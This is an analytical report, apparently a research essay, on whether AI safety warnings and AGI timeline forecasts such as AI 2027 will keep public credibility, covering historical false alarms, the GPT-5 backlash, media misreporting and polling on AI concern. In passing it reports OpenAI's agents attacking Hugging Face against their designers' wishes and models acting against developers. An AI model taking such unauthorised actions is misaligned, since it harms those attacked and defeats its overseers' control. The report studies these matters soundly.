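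Martin and the Laugheads gave up their flood prediction but went on believing in messages from space. If AI forecasters behave like them in 2028, they will stop mentioning 2027 and keep their general outlook, while some of their less committed followers leave. An outsider could not tell from that alone whether the outlook was sound, since a reasonable person who gets one date wrong may still have good grounds to worry. Whether the forecasters explain what they got wrong would be more informative. The AI Futures Project has explained errors in its earlier predictions, though it has not yet had to do so after a failure that the general public noticed.

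### Why some concerns survived

Pandemic planning outlived its false alarm, while the fear of grey goo disappeared. The cases suggest some reasons for the difference.

| Warning | Body with a continuing duty | Smaller harms people could see | Evidence apart from the forecast | The concern afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famine | UN food agency | Famines of the 1970s | Harvests, which improved | Fear of overpopulation faded, work on hunger continued |
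| Swine flu | CDC | Flu every winter | Past pandemics, laboratory tests | Survived |
| Y2K | Temporary offices | A few computer failures | Tests with the clock moved forward | Ended with the repairs |
| Grey goo | None | None | Theory, which leading chemists disputed | Disappeared, apart from rules on fine particles |

An institution with a continuing duty helps because its staff keep working on the problem even if no one still believes the original forecaster. Ford's campaign failed publicly, but the CDC still had to choose a flu vaccine for the following year. An office whose duty was to test each new model would be harder to close in 2028 than one set up to prepare for AGI in 2027, because it would still have models to test.

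Smaller harms remind people that the danger is real, but they can also draw attention away from the larger risk. Aid agencies kept working on hunger but did not stay worried about overpopulation, and nanotechnology regulators came to focus on fine particles. Governments could likewise stay interested in AI because of fraud and cyberattacks, but lose interest in whether anyone can control a much more capable system.

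A concern can survive after its forecaster is discredited if there is evidence for it apart from the forecast. People didn't need to trust Sencer to know that the 1918 flu pandemic had happened. For AI, the closest equivalents are experiments and incidents in which models act against their designers' wishes, which would remain on record even if every predicted date for AGI proved wrong. But no loss of control on the scale of the 1918 pandemic has occurred, so a legislator would still have to accept an argument about what small incidents imply for stronger systems.

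Four cases cannot establish any of this firmly. People remember these warnings because they became famous failures, and nobody knows how many others were forgotten or became routine policy. The outcomes are also hard to classify. Some people see Y2K as a concern that died, while others see it as a problem that was successfully fixed. Even if the outcomes were clear, a pattern could be a coincidence. If each concern had an even chance of surviving, a given yes-or-no feature would have a 1 in 16 chance of matching all four results, and someone who tried ten unrelated features would have about a 48% chance of finding at least one perfect match.

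Pandemic planning after 1976, however, shows that a public false alarm does not always destroy the concern behind it. The false alarm still hurt Sencer, and the planning depended on an agency that existed before he gave the warning.

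## The August 2025 claims that AI had stalled

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and many users were disappointed. Within days, two White House officials had declared the warnings about AGI wrong. No prominent forecast of AGI had yet fallen due, whereas Ehrlich's critics had to wait for his dates to pass. The episode is the closest precedent so far for how critics of AI safety might respond in 2028 if AGI has not arrived by then.

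### A disappointing product

Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* explains that OpenAI had led people to expect a much bigger model and a big jump in ability with each new GPT number. Sam Altman, its CEO, had raised hopes further. Gary Marcus wrote in The New York Times that Altman had implied GPT-5 could be tantamount to AGI. Zvi thought this unfair, because Altman had hinted that AGI might come fairly soon but had never said GPT-5 would be it.

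GPT-5 turned out to be a refinement of OpenAI's earlier models, and the launch went badly. The software meant to send each question to a suitable version of the model broke. Usage limits were tight, and many people missed the personality of the older GPT-4o so much that OpenAI brought it back. Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up some things". Critics shared examples of GPT-5 failing at simple sums and old riddles, though Zvi pointed out that people had altered the riddles to make it fail.

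AI looked much better on tests. GPT-5 fell exactly on the exponential trend in METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. In July, AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. But in August METR published research showing that AI agents often wrote working code that was too untidy or poorly tested to use as it stood. Automatic scoring may therefore have overstated the models' abilities.

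Part of the gap between the public's impression and the scores came from the timing of releases. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI had released few major updates between GPT-3 and GPT-4, whereas GPT-4o, o1, o3 and several rivals' models all appeared between GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 was a large improvement on GPT-4 but a small one on o3, which was four months old. Transformer wrote that OpenAI could have avoided the trouble by calling o3 "GPT-5". If that is right, many people's idea of how fast AI was improving depended on how OpenAI named its models.

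### What Sacks thought had failed

David Sacks posted his verdict on X on 9 August, two days after GPT-5's release, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* includes the full text and an endorsement by the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen liked GPT-5 but thought it counted against the more extreme forecasts of utopia or destruction.

Sacks praised AI's "strong improvement in quality, usability, and price/performance" and did not say that it had stalled. He wrote that the "Doomer narratives" had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He thought the opposite was happening and gave three reasons, but he did not name any forecast that they disproved.

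He observed that the leading models were clustering around similar scores. This does not contradict *AI 2027*, which did not predict that one company would be far ahead by mid-2025. In its scenario, the take-off from fully automated coding to superintelligence happens over the course of 2027. Similar scores in 2025 are equally compatible with a take-off two years later and with no take-off at all.

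Sacks also pointed out that companies kept overtaking each other, which "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". This is a sound argument that no company had achieved a rapid take-off by August 2025. Sacks could have used it against Yudkowsky's 2001 guess of a take-off by 2020, but it does not refute predictions about 2027.

His remaining observation was that models were specialising in coding, mathematics or personality instead of one becoming all-knowing. This is some evidence against a single winner. It is hardly evidence against *AI 2027*, because a model that is unusually good at coding fits the start of that scenario. As Antena 3 summarises it, AI agents first automate programming and AI research, which then leads to the intelligence explosion.

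Sacks also called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself", because people still had to prompt the models and check their output. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, contrasted this with a survey showing that layoffs had jumped 140% in July, with nearly half connected to AI and "technological updates". One month of layoffs is weak evidence. Sacks described the models of the day fairly, but the most prominent warnings about jobs concerned the following years, so his description did not refute them.

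Even if all of Sacks's observations were correct, they would address only one fear about AI. He worried most that a single company, or a company allied with the state, would control everyone's information, and competition does make that less likely. But the central worry in AI safety is that developers may be unable to control very capable models. Having five developers does not reduce that risk, and could increase it if each rushes to keep up with the others.

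Sacks twice acknowledged that the situation might change. Axios quoted one of these caveats, but Lichtenberg's Fortune article left out both, which suggests that the press can drop sceptics' caveats too. Lichtenberg also wrote that "the ultimate doomer prediction" hadn't come to pass, without saying when anyone had expected it to.

### "Effectively proven wrong"

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, made the broader claim that the notion of imminent AGI was a harmful distraction and "now effectively proven wrong". He promised to explain later. Zvi thought the claim reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year, because GPT-5's release was some evidence of what OpenAI had ready. He thought it plainly false for the periods that matter to policy.

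Some invented numbers illustrate how much one disappointing model should change a forecast. Suppose someone gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and thought a launch like GPT-5's had a 50% chance of happening if AGI was that close and a 75% chance if it wasn't. After the launch, the probability of AGI by 2027 should fall to 0.125 ÷ (0.125 + 0.5625), or about 18%, which is a real reduction. For it to fall to 1%, which is closer to "effectively proven wrong", the launch would have to be 33 times as likely if AGI was further off than if it was that close. One company's botched launch of a model that was on trend cannot be nearly that informative.

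Dario Amodei's well-known prediction that AI would soon be writing 90% of code did come due that summer. It would have been a much better target, but Sacks's post did not mention it. Anthropic stood by its main forecast. At the end of August, Jack Clark said things were "pretty well on track" for powerful AI that could be built by the end of 2026, with many copies running in 2027, though he added that there were many reasons it might not happen.

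### How safety advocates answered

Transformer replied that the public had misread the launch and that OpenAI was partly to blame. In 2023 Altman had told Congress that gradual releases gave people and institutions time to adjust. Transformer agreed, and thought that GPT-4, o1 and o3 had done much to make politicians take AGI seriously, but that GPT-5 might have undone some of that. It feared that people like Sacks would acquire "a false sense of security" and that preparing for AGI would seem less urgent.

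Zvi compared the reaction to the panic of January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a good but unexceptional model and many Americans concluded that China had caught up. He thought people were now making the same mistake in reverse. He also complained about the coverage in the Financial Times, which had asked whether AI was hitting a wall and had at first printed only half of a comment from the policy researcher Miles Brundage, adding the rest later.

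In his most memorable reply, he imagined someone being told in 1911 that their warnings since 1906 of a great-power war had been a fever dream, because no war had come. The analogy shows that it is silly to call a forecast wrong before it is due, but not that the forecast is right. Someone who had been warning of grey goo since 1986 could have made the same argument in 1991. Much of the analogy's force comes from readers knowing that war broke out in 1914.

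Advocates of AI safety also made concessions. Zvi agreed that GPT-5's release was overhyped, and that Amodei's prediction about code had been poor and should lower people's confidence in Anthropic's other forecasts. He criticized himself for having been too gentle about the prediction at the time. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, said GPT-5 was overhyped and badly launched, but good and about on trend, and he saw little reason to change his mind in either direction. Neither thought the case for AI safety depended on GPT-5.

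By December, doubts about AI had spread well beyond one product. Fortune (2025) had reported in October that customers and investors were growing sceptical of the enormous spending on AI, and on 15 December MIT Technology Review published *The great AI hype correction of 2025* (2025). The same package included the interviews in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Helen Toner's fear about 2027, voiced in those interviews, was the most important concession because she was worried about her own side's claims.

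Those who replied were strongest on the narrow point that nothing had been disproved, but they explained less well why the public should have known this. A reader who had heard "AGI by 2027" from one technologist and "GPT-5 will be amazing" from another could easily have taken the two as one promise.

Not every journalist sided with Sacks. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), published in The Atlantic on 21 August, described the pessimists as more panicked and "harder to dismiss". In it Max Tegmark, a leading campaigner and the president of the Future of Life Institute, said that people were "two years away from something we could lose control over". His estimate implied a date of August 2027 and came two weeks after the White House had mocked near-term predictions.

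### Marcus's charge

Marcus made a different criticism of the warnings, which he calls an own goal. In his view, people who proclaimed that AGI was near wanted to slow AI down but instead sped it up, by giving the companies free publicity and persuading the White House that chatbots were vital to the nation's survival.

Marcus drafted the charge in the summer of 2025 but published it only on the day that another critic, Casey Mock, released a similar essay. *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026), a blog post, dates Mock's essay to 2 March 2026. By then Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon. According to Marcus, Amodei had refused to let the government use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and for drones that act without human control, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had turned to a more compliant OpenAI. Mock likened the situation to a six-year-old raised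 on McDonald's commercials. Marcus thought that hype about AGI might partly explain why Hegseth was so aggressive.

Marcus's doubts about near dates also predated the GPT-5 launch, or at least did not depend on it. In a passage he reprints from his draft, he writes that timelines of two to three years "don't even pass the sniff test", and he supports this with the failings of earlier models, such as o3's tendency to make up facts. He was not an accelerationist. In the autumn of 2025 he put AGI perhaps eight to 15 years away, and in March he wrote that even 10 to 20 years would not be a lot of time to prepare.

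Some evidence supports him. Antena 3 reports that Vice-President JD Vance appeared to refer to *AI 2027* in May 2025 while talking about an AI arms race with China. The scenario had therefore probably reached the top of the government and become part of the argument for racing, since any warning that AI will soon decide who rules the world also gives governments a reason to want it first.

However, Krishnan and Sacks belonged to the same administration and had dismissed the idea of imminent AGI seven months earlier. They still wanted American chips and models to win as much of the market as possible. Zvi observed that they had held this aim for months before GPT-5 came out, and that the launch only gave them a new talking point. This is some evidence against the theory that the administration was eager for AI because it believed AGI was near, though other officials, including those at the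 Pentagon, may have held different views.

The AI companies were also making the same promises, with far larger budgets. In a December 2025 essay summarised in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, James O'Sullivan, a digital humanities lecturer, wrote that the people predicting superintelligence most loudly were those building it. If so, independent campaigners may have added little to the hype. Marcus offers no way to separate their effect from that of the companies, and there may be no way to do so.

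Mock's essay contains the stronger claim that the predictions of the "doomer community" have almost all been wrong. This is false for the pace of AI, which the bolder forecasters have predicted better than most people. It is more defensible for politics, since few of them seem to have planned for a defence secretary like Hegseth.

### An honest update reported as a retreat

The second wave of bad publicity came from forecasters rightly updating their predictions. At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model with somewhat later dates, and Kokotajlo wrote on X that progress had been a little slower than in *AI 2027*. The Guardian ran a headline saying that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The Irish Examiner ran the same story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* and said he had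 "rolled back his timeline for AI doom".

The claims became more dramatic as other outlets retold the story. On 6 January the Croatian technology site Bug published *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027*, under a headline saying that Kokotajlo had predicted AI would destroy humanity by 2027 and had now changed his mind. A day later eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described a "Leading AI Doomsayer" rethinking humanity's end. By 19 January *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) was reporting that he had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and that the authors were "going back on their predictions". The scenario's ending in which AI kills everyone is set in the 2030s.

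*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's reply of 27 January, accuses The Guardian, The Independent and others of "substantial errors". Several newspapers had compared Kokotajlo's old most likely year, 2027, with a new median. His median at the time had been 2028, so the comparison would have shown a one-year delay even if he had not changed his mind. The newspapers had also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, but the site showed Eli Lifland's later dates by default.

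The result greatly exaggerated the delay. Readers were told that superintelligence had slipped seven years, from 2027 to 2034, but tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'* reports that Kokotajlo's own rough estimate was now around 2030, which suggests a delay of about two years.

The group shared the blame with the newspapers. It admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's numbers. Some of the coverage was fair. Antena 3's account of the Guardian article kept the explanation that 2027 had been only a "most likely" guess, and tportal quoted the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez, who disagreed with the dates but said that experts did not dispute the underlying danger.

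Academics made similar mistakes. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, wrote that *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* assert that superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within the next decade. The scenario in *AI 2027* moved faster than its authors' median forecasts, and Yudkowsky gives no dates.

The correction did not spread as widely as the error. In April Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates forward again, writing "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", and in August they moved them slightly further forward. Yet on 12 October 2026 Auton AI News published *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), which presented the January story as current news. The site is obscure and its article proves little about the press as a whole, but anyone searching for Kokotajlo's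 views that month could have found it.

Kokotajlo had said all along that he was uncertain. When the evidence changed, he moved his forecast by a couple of years and published his reasons. Several newspapers treated the update as an admission of error, which is discouraging for people who hope that frequent public updates will protect a forecaster. Forecasters who quietly stop mentioning a date avoid this kind of coverage.

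### The plateau that did not come

AI kept improving in 2026, contrary to predictions that it would stop. The best FrontierMath score rose from 40% to 94% in nine months. In March 2025, Todd had argued that four sources of progress would all keep working through 2028: training on more data, reinforcement learning, giving models longer to think, and building better agents. All four were still working in October 2026. The length of tasks AI could complete was also growing faster than Kokotajlo and colleagues had assumed.

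Progress was still slower than in *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project calculated that, at the pace of 2025, the take-off that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Sceptics can fairly cite this delay, but it does not resemble a plateau.

What the officials actually said proved more accurate than the general idea that AI had stalled. Krishnan's claim held up in its narrow sense, because a year after GPT-5 experts still did not agree that anyone had built AGI. Sacks's observation about competition also held up, with no real sign against it until November 2026, when METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was much larger than OpenAI's figure for itself. If both figures are right, Anthropic may be starting to pull away, which is what Sacks said take-off would look like, but the two figures do not measure exactly the same thing.

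His claim that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives held up worst. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though their designers had not wanted them to.

Some prominent sceptics did not change their minds. Marcus's March 2026 essay still calls AGI a promise "not yet delivered". In September the computer scientist Cal Newport maintained in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot create superintelligent AI because nobody knows how. Neither position depended on GPT-5, so progress on benchmarks does not refute either. The predictions that did badly were vaguer. The magazine The Argument reviewed forecasts for 2025 at the turn of the year and found that people had done strikingly poorly when they simply reasoned from disliking AI or from liking technology.

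### Blame and recovery

Sacks attacked very soon after GPT-5's release and didn't need a failed forecast to do so. He already held his position, and the release gave him an occasion to state it. Opponents will presumably be at least as quick in January 2028, when they may have real failures to quote.

Some people were also blamed undeservedly. OpenAI had oversold and mishandled a product, but Sacks drew his conclusion about "Doomers", many of whom had criticised OpenAI for years. The difference between a company that promises AGI and a campaigner who fears it matters a great deal to campaigners, but people who wanted to reject both seem to have cared little about it.

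Attention to the warnings recovered. Thirteen months after Sacks's post, remarks by Anthropic employees about extinction produced what Newport called a "tsunami of media attention". Attention is not the same as trust, however, and several things had changed in between, including the models themselves and the attack on Hugging Face. Advocates' arguments in August 2025 may have helped, but the low mood lasted at least until December, and the new results of early 2026 are a likelier reason it ended than anything Transformer or Zvi wrote.

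If that is what ended the episode, it offers limited reassurance about 2028. Patience worked for advocates in 2025 because the next models were a few months away and turned out to be much better. Something similar could happen if the predicted dates in late 2027 pass while AI is still improving quickly. But if they pass because progress has slowed, no new model will restore the credibility of the people who named those dates.

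## Whether public concern follows AI progress

The main polls from the months after the disappointment with GPT-5 show no drop in Americans' concern about AI, which suggests that the disappointment did not persuade them AI was harmless. This is only partly reassuring about 2028, because the polls mostly measure something other than the reputation of AI safety.

Pollsters ask whether people think AI is advancing fast, whether they worry about it in general, whether they believe it could cause a catastrophe, and occasionally whom they trust. Answers to these questions can change independently, and only trust in the people giving the warnings bears directly on their reputation. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought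 up *The Terminator*. Pollsters could count him as worried about AI even if he had never heard of Kokotajlo or predictions about 2027, and he would have no reason to change his answer if AGI didn't arrive by the predicted date.

### The questions that pollsters repeat

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that long-running, comparable data on opinions about AI is rare because most surveys ask a question only once. A few American pollsters have repeated their questions.

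Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Its June 2026 poll had 3,488 participants and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. Since April 2023, the pollster YouGov has asked how concerned people are about AI causing the end of the human race. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) surveyed 20,810 adults. Later samples have been far smaller, such as the 1,099 people in YouGov (2026), which had a margin of error of 3.8 points.

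Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) uses a yearly survey with Bentley University to report whether Americans think AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac University asks people whether AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports Quinnipiac's results from before and after the release of GPT-5.

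| Pollster | Answer | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 37% (November 2021, different wording), 38% (December 2022), 52% (August 2023), 51% (August 2024), 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (December 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025), 45% (April 2026) |
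| YouGov | AI's effects on society will be negative | 34% (December 2024), 40% (March 2025), 47% (June 2025), 46% (April 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| Bloomberg Government, for Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) |

The YouGov polls each sampled about 1,100 people, so a change of less than five or six points between two of them could easily be due to chance. The context of the extinction question also varied. In April 2023 it was one of only three questions, but in April 2026 it came at the end of a long survey, right after a question about trusting AI with deadly force.

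### ChatGPT, GPT-5 and the summer of 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Two weeks later, 38% of Pew's participants were more concerned than excited about AI, and by the following August 52% were. No later change in Pew's series has been nearly as large. GPT-4, the open letter asking for a six-month pause and the statement on extinction risk all appeared between the two polls, so the polls don't show how much of the increase came from the products and how much from the warnings.

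General concern then stayed between 50% and 52% for three years. During that time AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and began writing most of the code at some AI companies. If concern followed progress at all closely, it should have kept rising.

Concern that AI could cause human extinction fell while AI was improving. YouGov found 46% of respondents concerned in April 2023, within two weeks of the open letter. By late 2024 the figure was 36%, in a YouGov survey of 1,110 people reported by MarketingProfs. It then rose to 43% by June 2025 (YouGov, 2025). No prominent AGI forecast had failed before the ten-point fall, so a similar fall in 2028 would not prove that missed dates had caused it. Concern can apparently drop that far just because the subject gets less news coverage.

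Polls taken before and after GPT-5's release in August 2025 show no meaningful fall in public concern. Between June 2025 and spring 2026, YouGov's figure for extinction went from 43% to 45%, and its figure for negative effects on society went from 47% to 46%. Pew's measure rose by two points between June 2025 and June 2026. These changes are too small to mean much. Quinnipiac's measure of harm in daily life rose by 11 points, and Gallup's yearly figure rose by eight, returning to about its 2023 level.

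These gaps between polls are long enough that public concern could have dipped in the autumn of 2025 and recovered when better models arrived early in 2026 without any pollster in the table noticing. YouGov (2025) did run a survey a week after the launch, in which 36% said AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits and 25% said the opposite, but a single survey cannot show a change. At most, the polls show that David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan did no lasting damage to public concern when they declared the warnings wrong. Most people probably never heard about their declaration.

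The third period is harder to judge because Pew's latest poll ended in June 2026, just before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei gave their warnings in September. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September, provides the best sign of a change. It reports that 61% of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity, up from 42% in 2023, while the figure for conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If liberals are about a quarter of adults, their change alone would add about five points to the national figure. But some of that change may have happened before July, because the comparison is with 2023.

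Other polls from that month suggest that concern rose but don't give the size of the increase. They include YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which describes a similar change in Britain after the September warnings.

Comparing different pollsters' results doesn't help show whether the summer's events alarmed people. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports a Fox News poll from early in the year in which 59% said AI was moving too fast. YouGov (2026) found 71% in May, and a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found 64% in October, as the Los Angeles Times reported. The October figure is higher than Fox News's but lower than YouGov's, so concern appears to have risen or fallen depending on which earlier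 poll is used.

Concern therefore rose after ChatGPT, did not measurably fall after GPT-5, and probably rose again in the autumn of 2026, at least among American liberals. The latest of these polls was taken in October, before Christiano's lectures and METR's report on Anthropic, so none measures the public's reaction to the November warnings.

### How many people expect a catastrophe

Four polls from 2026 give very different answers. Jain (2026) analysed one for the magazine The Argument in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) covers another, which the firm Public First conducted for Politico. The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

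| Reported by | Date in 2026 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | May–June | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% of voters |
| YouGov | March–April | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| The Blaze | September | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |

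Most of this range probably comes from the wording. People can be concerned about an event they think has a one in a hundred chance, and they can agree that a threat is possible without thinking it likely. The 73% quoted by campaigners and the 27% quoted by sceptics may therefore reflect nearly the same public opinion.

People also don't seem to work out their answers very carefully. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. A few weeks later, 45% were concerned that AI would. AI is a technology, so the first figure should be at least as high as the second. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but if people had settled views about extinction, the figure for the broader question would probably have been clearly higher.

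Jain found that only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. About 27% thought AI would probably kill everyone, but a quarter of all voters thought so and still didn't rank AI that high. So roughly 7% of the people who thought extinction likely counted AI as a top issue, hardly more than among voters in general. In the Politico poll, 17% said AI would "almost certainly" destroy humanity. Wennerberg would expect people who believed that to be frantic, but nearly all of them clearly aren't.

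A belief held this lightly could survive a failed prediction, because people who have never acted on it have little reason to check it again. Their inaction also makes the belief less useful to campaigners than the percentages suggest. In April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of the end of humanity concerned more Americans than AI did.

### What might drive concern

Only one of these surveys, run by the online psychology research group Clearer Thinking, tested statistically what predicts concern. Its model explained just 8% of the variation between people. Being a woman and being spiritual predicted slightly more concern, and political alignment had no significant effect. These differences explain little about changes over time, such as those in 2023, because the proportion of women in the population barely changes from year to year. No study here followed the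 same people over time, so the explanations below rest on timing and on comparisons between groups.

News coverage best matches the timing of rises in public concern. Concern jumped in the first half of 2023 and apparently again in September 2026, and in both periods well-known people were telling journalists that AI might kill everyone. But coverage does not always raise concern. When Britain held an AI safety summit in November 2023, newspapers were full of talk of the end of humanity. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that only 18% of Britons thought first of human survival when AI came up, while 50% thought of everyday matters such as jobs. Those figures had barely changed since YouGov's previous poll. Headlines may make people more likely to tell pollsters they are worried without making the worry important to them.

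CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects. Both concerns grew between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), with the share of people expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rising from 56% to 70% and more people expecting harm in their daily lives.

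In other surveys, fear for jobs and general concern about AI moved separately. In Pew's surveys, the share of people who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years rose from 64% to 71% between August 2024 and June 2026, while general concern rose by one point. In YouGov's surveys, the share of American workers expecting fewer jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. Over much the same period, the share of Americans who thought AI would be bad for society rose by 13 points. Fear for jobs may help to explain which people are worried about AI, but it explains changes in concern over time poorly.

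Data centres cannot explain the 2023 rise in concern, because few people outside the industry were arguing about them then, but they may be keeping general worry high now. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 31% strongly, and Draeger cites a poll in which electricity costs were a bigger concern than job losses. Someone whose electricity bill has doubled will still be angry in January 2028, whether or not AGI has arrived. That anger might help to pass a law on power supplies, but not necessarily one that makes companies test whether their models obey instructions.

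Using AI does not seem to reassure people much. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 51% had used it to research a topic, up from 37% in April 2025, and 27% had never used it, down from 33%. Expectations of harm rose over the same eleven months. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) likewise found that about half of adults used chatbots, but Americans, including younger ones, were deeply sceptical of AI.

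Within a single poll, however, regular users are more optimistic about AI. In June 2025, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly thought it would be good for society and 27% thought it would be bad. People who like AI are probably more inclined to use it, so this doesn't prove that using it changed their minds. But in late 2024, 49% of those who claimed to know a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of everyone. People can find AI useful and still think a later version might be lethal, as many at the AI companies roughly do.

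Republicans had been more concerned about AI than Democrats since 2021, according to a Pew analysis reproduced in *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). By June 2025 the parties were level, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited. The national share had hardly changed in two years, so Democrats had become more concerned and Republicans less.

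Democrats have since become more concerned than Republicans. In YouGov's September 2026 poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. In the October survey reported by the Los Angeles Times, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, and 67% of all adults disapproved of Trump's handling of it. Some Democrats may have turned against AI because a president they dislike has embraced it, which would explain why the parties moved in opposite directions even though both were watching the same technology.

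The public is not yet fully divided by party on AI. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg centre, called the lack of polarisation striking compared with almost every other issue, and CBS News found that views didn't closely follow party. In the Politico poll, 61% of people who had voted for the right and 72% of those who had voted for the left saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The gap was slightly wider on support for a pause, which 44% of the right and 58% of the left wanted.

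If concern about AI becomes partisan, a failed AGI prediction will probably change fewer minds, because many people will already have taken a side. The reputational damage would then fall mainly on the AI safety groups that need votes from both parties.

### Whether people expect AGI by a certain date

A failed AGI prediction can disappoint only people who expected it to come true. None of these surveys includes a question about the year AGI will arrive, so nobody can use them to test whether people who expect AGI sooner worry more.

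In the spring of 2026, YouGov asked how likely AI was to eventually become more intelligent than people. Ten percent said it already was, 20% thought it very likely, 24% somewhat likely and 27% unlikely, while 19% weren't sure. The 10% who think it has already happened are unlikely to be waiting to see whether it happens in 2027.

The same survey asked people how AI compares with professionals at 22 kinds of work today, and then how it will compare in a decade. Each person answered for about 15 of the 22.

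| Work | AI is at least as good as professionals now | AI will be in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 67% | 64% |
| Creating software | 54% | 55% |
| Scientific research | 43% | 47% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 43% | 49% |
| Running a business | 29% | 33% |
| Performing surgery | 27% | 34% |

The public expects AI to improve surprisingly little over the next ten years. The figures for AI a decade from now are only one point higher than today's for software and four points higher for scientific research, the two kinds of work that AI forecasters expect AI to take over first. Only a third of people think AI will be able to run a business as well as a professional by 2036, whereas the AI Futures Project thinks AI may be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

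These answers are probably not firm forecasts. Some participants may have given nearly the same answers twice because the two lists looked alike, and the slight fall for translation is hard to take literally. If asked directly for a year, people might well name an early one, as those who think AI is already more intelligent presumably would. But few Americans seem to have expectations for the next decade that would be clearly contradicted if AI could not do everything by the end of 2027. If AI keeps improving even modestly, it will exceed what most of them expected.

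A March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll found that a slight majority of respondents thought AI was advancing faster than they had expected. This supports the readers who told Ó hÉigeartaigh that few people would accuse anyone of crying wolf while AI was visibly improving.

Support for precautions doesn't depend much on expecting very capable AI either. In the April survey, 75% of people wanted more regulation, but only 54% thought AI was already more intelligent than people or likely to become so, so at least 21% of Americans must want more regulation without holding that belief. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies, and about eight in ten people in the October survey called it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Much of this support would remain even if every American stopped believing in near-term AGI,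 though support for "regulation" may not extend to the particular laws that AI safety groups want.

### Trust in the people who give the warnings

No repeated survey appears to measure public trust in AI safety researchers, forecasters or campaigners. Pollsters instead ask about trust in AI and in companies. In April 2026, 23% of Americans trusted AI at least a fair amount to make ethical decisions. Gallup found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. CBS News reported that most people doubted companies would manage AI responsibly on their own.

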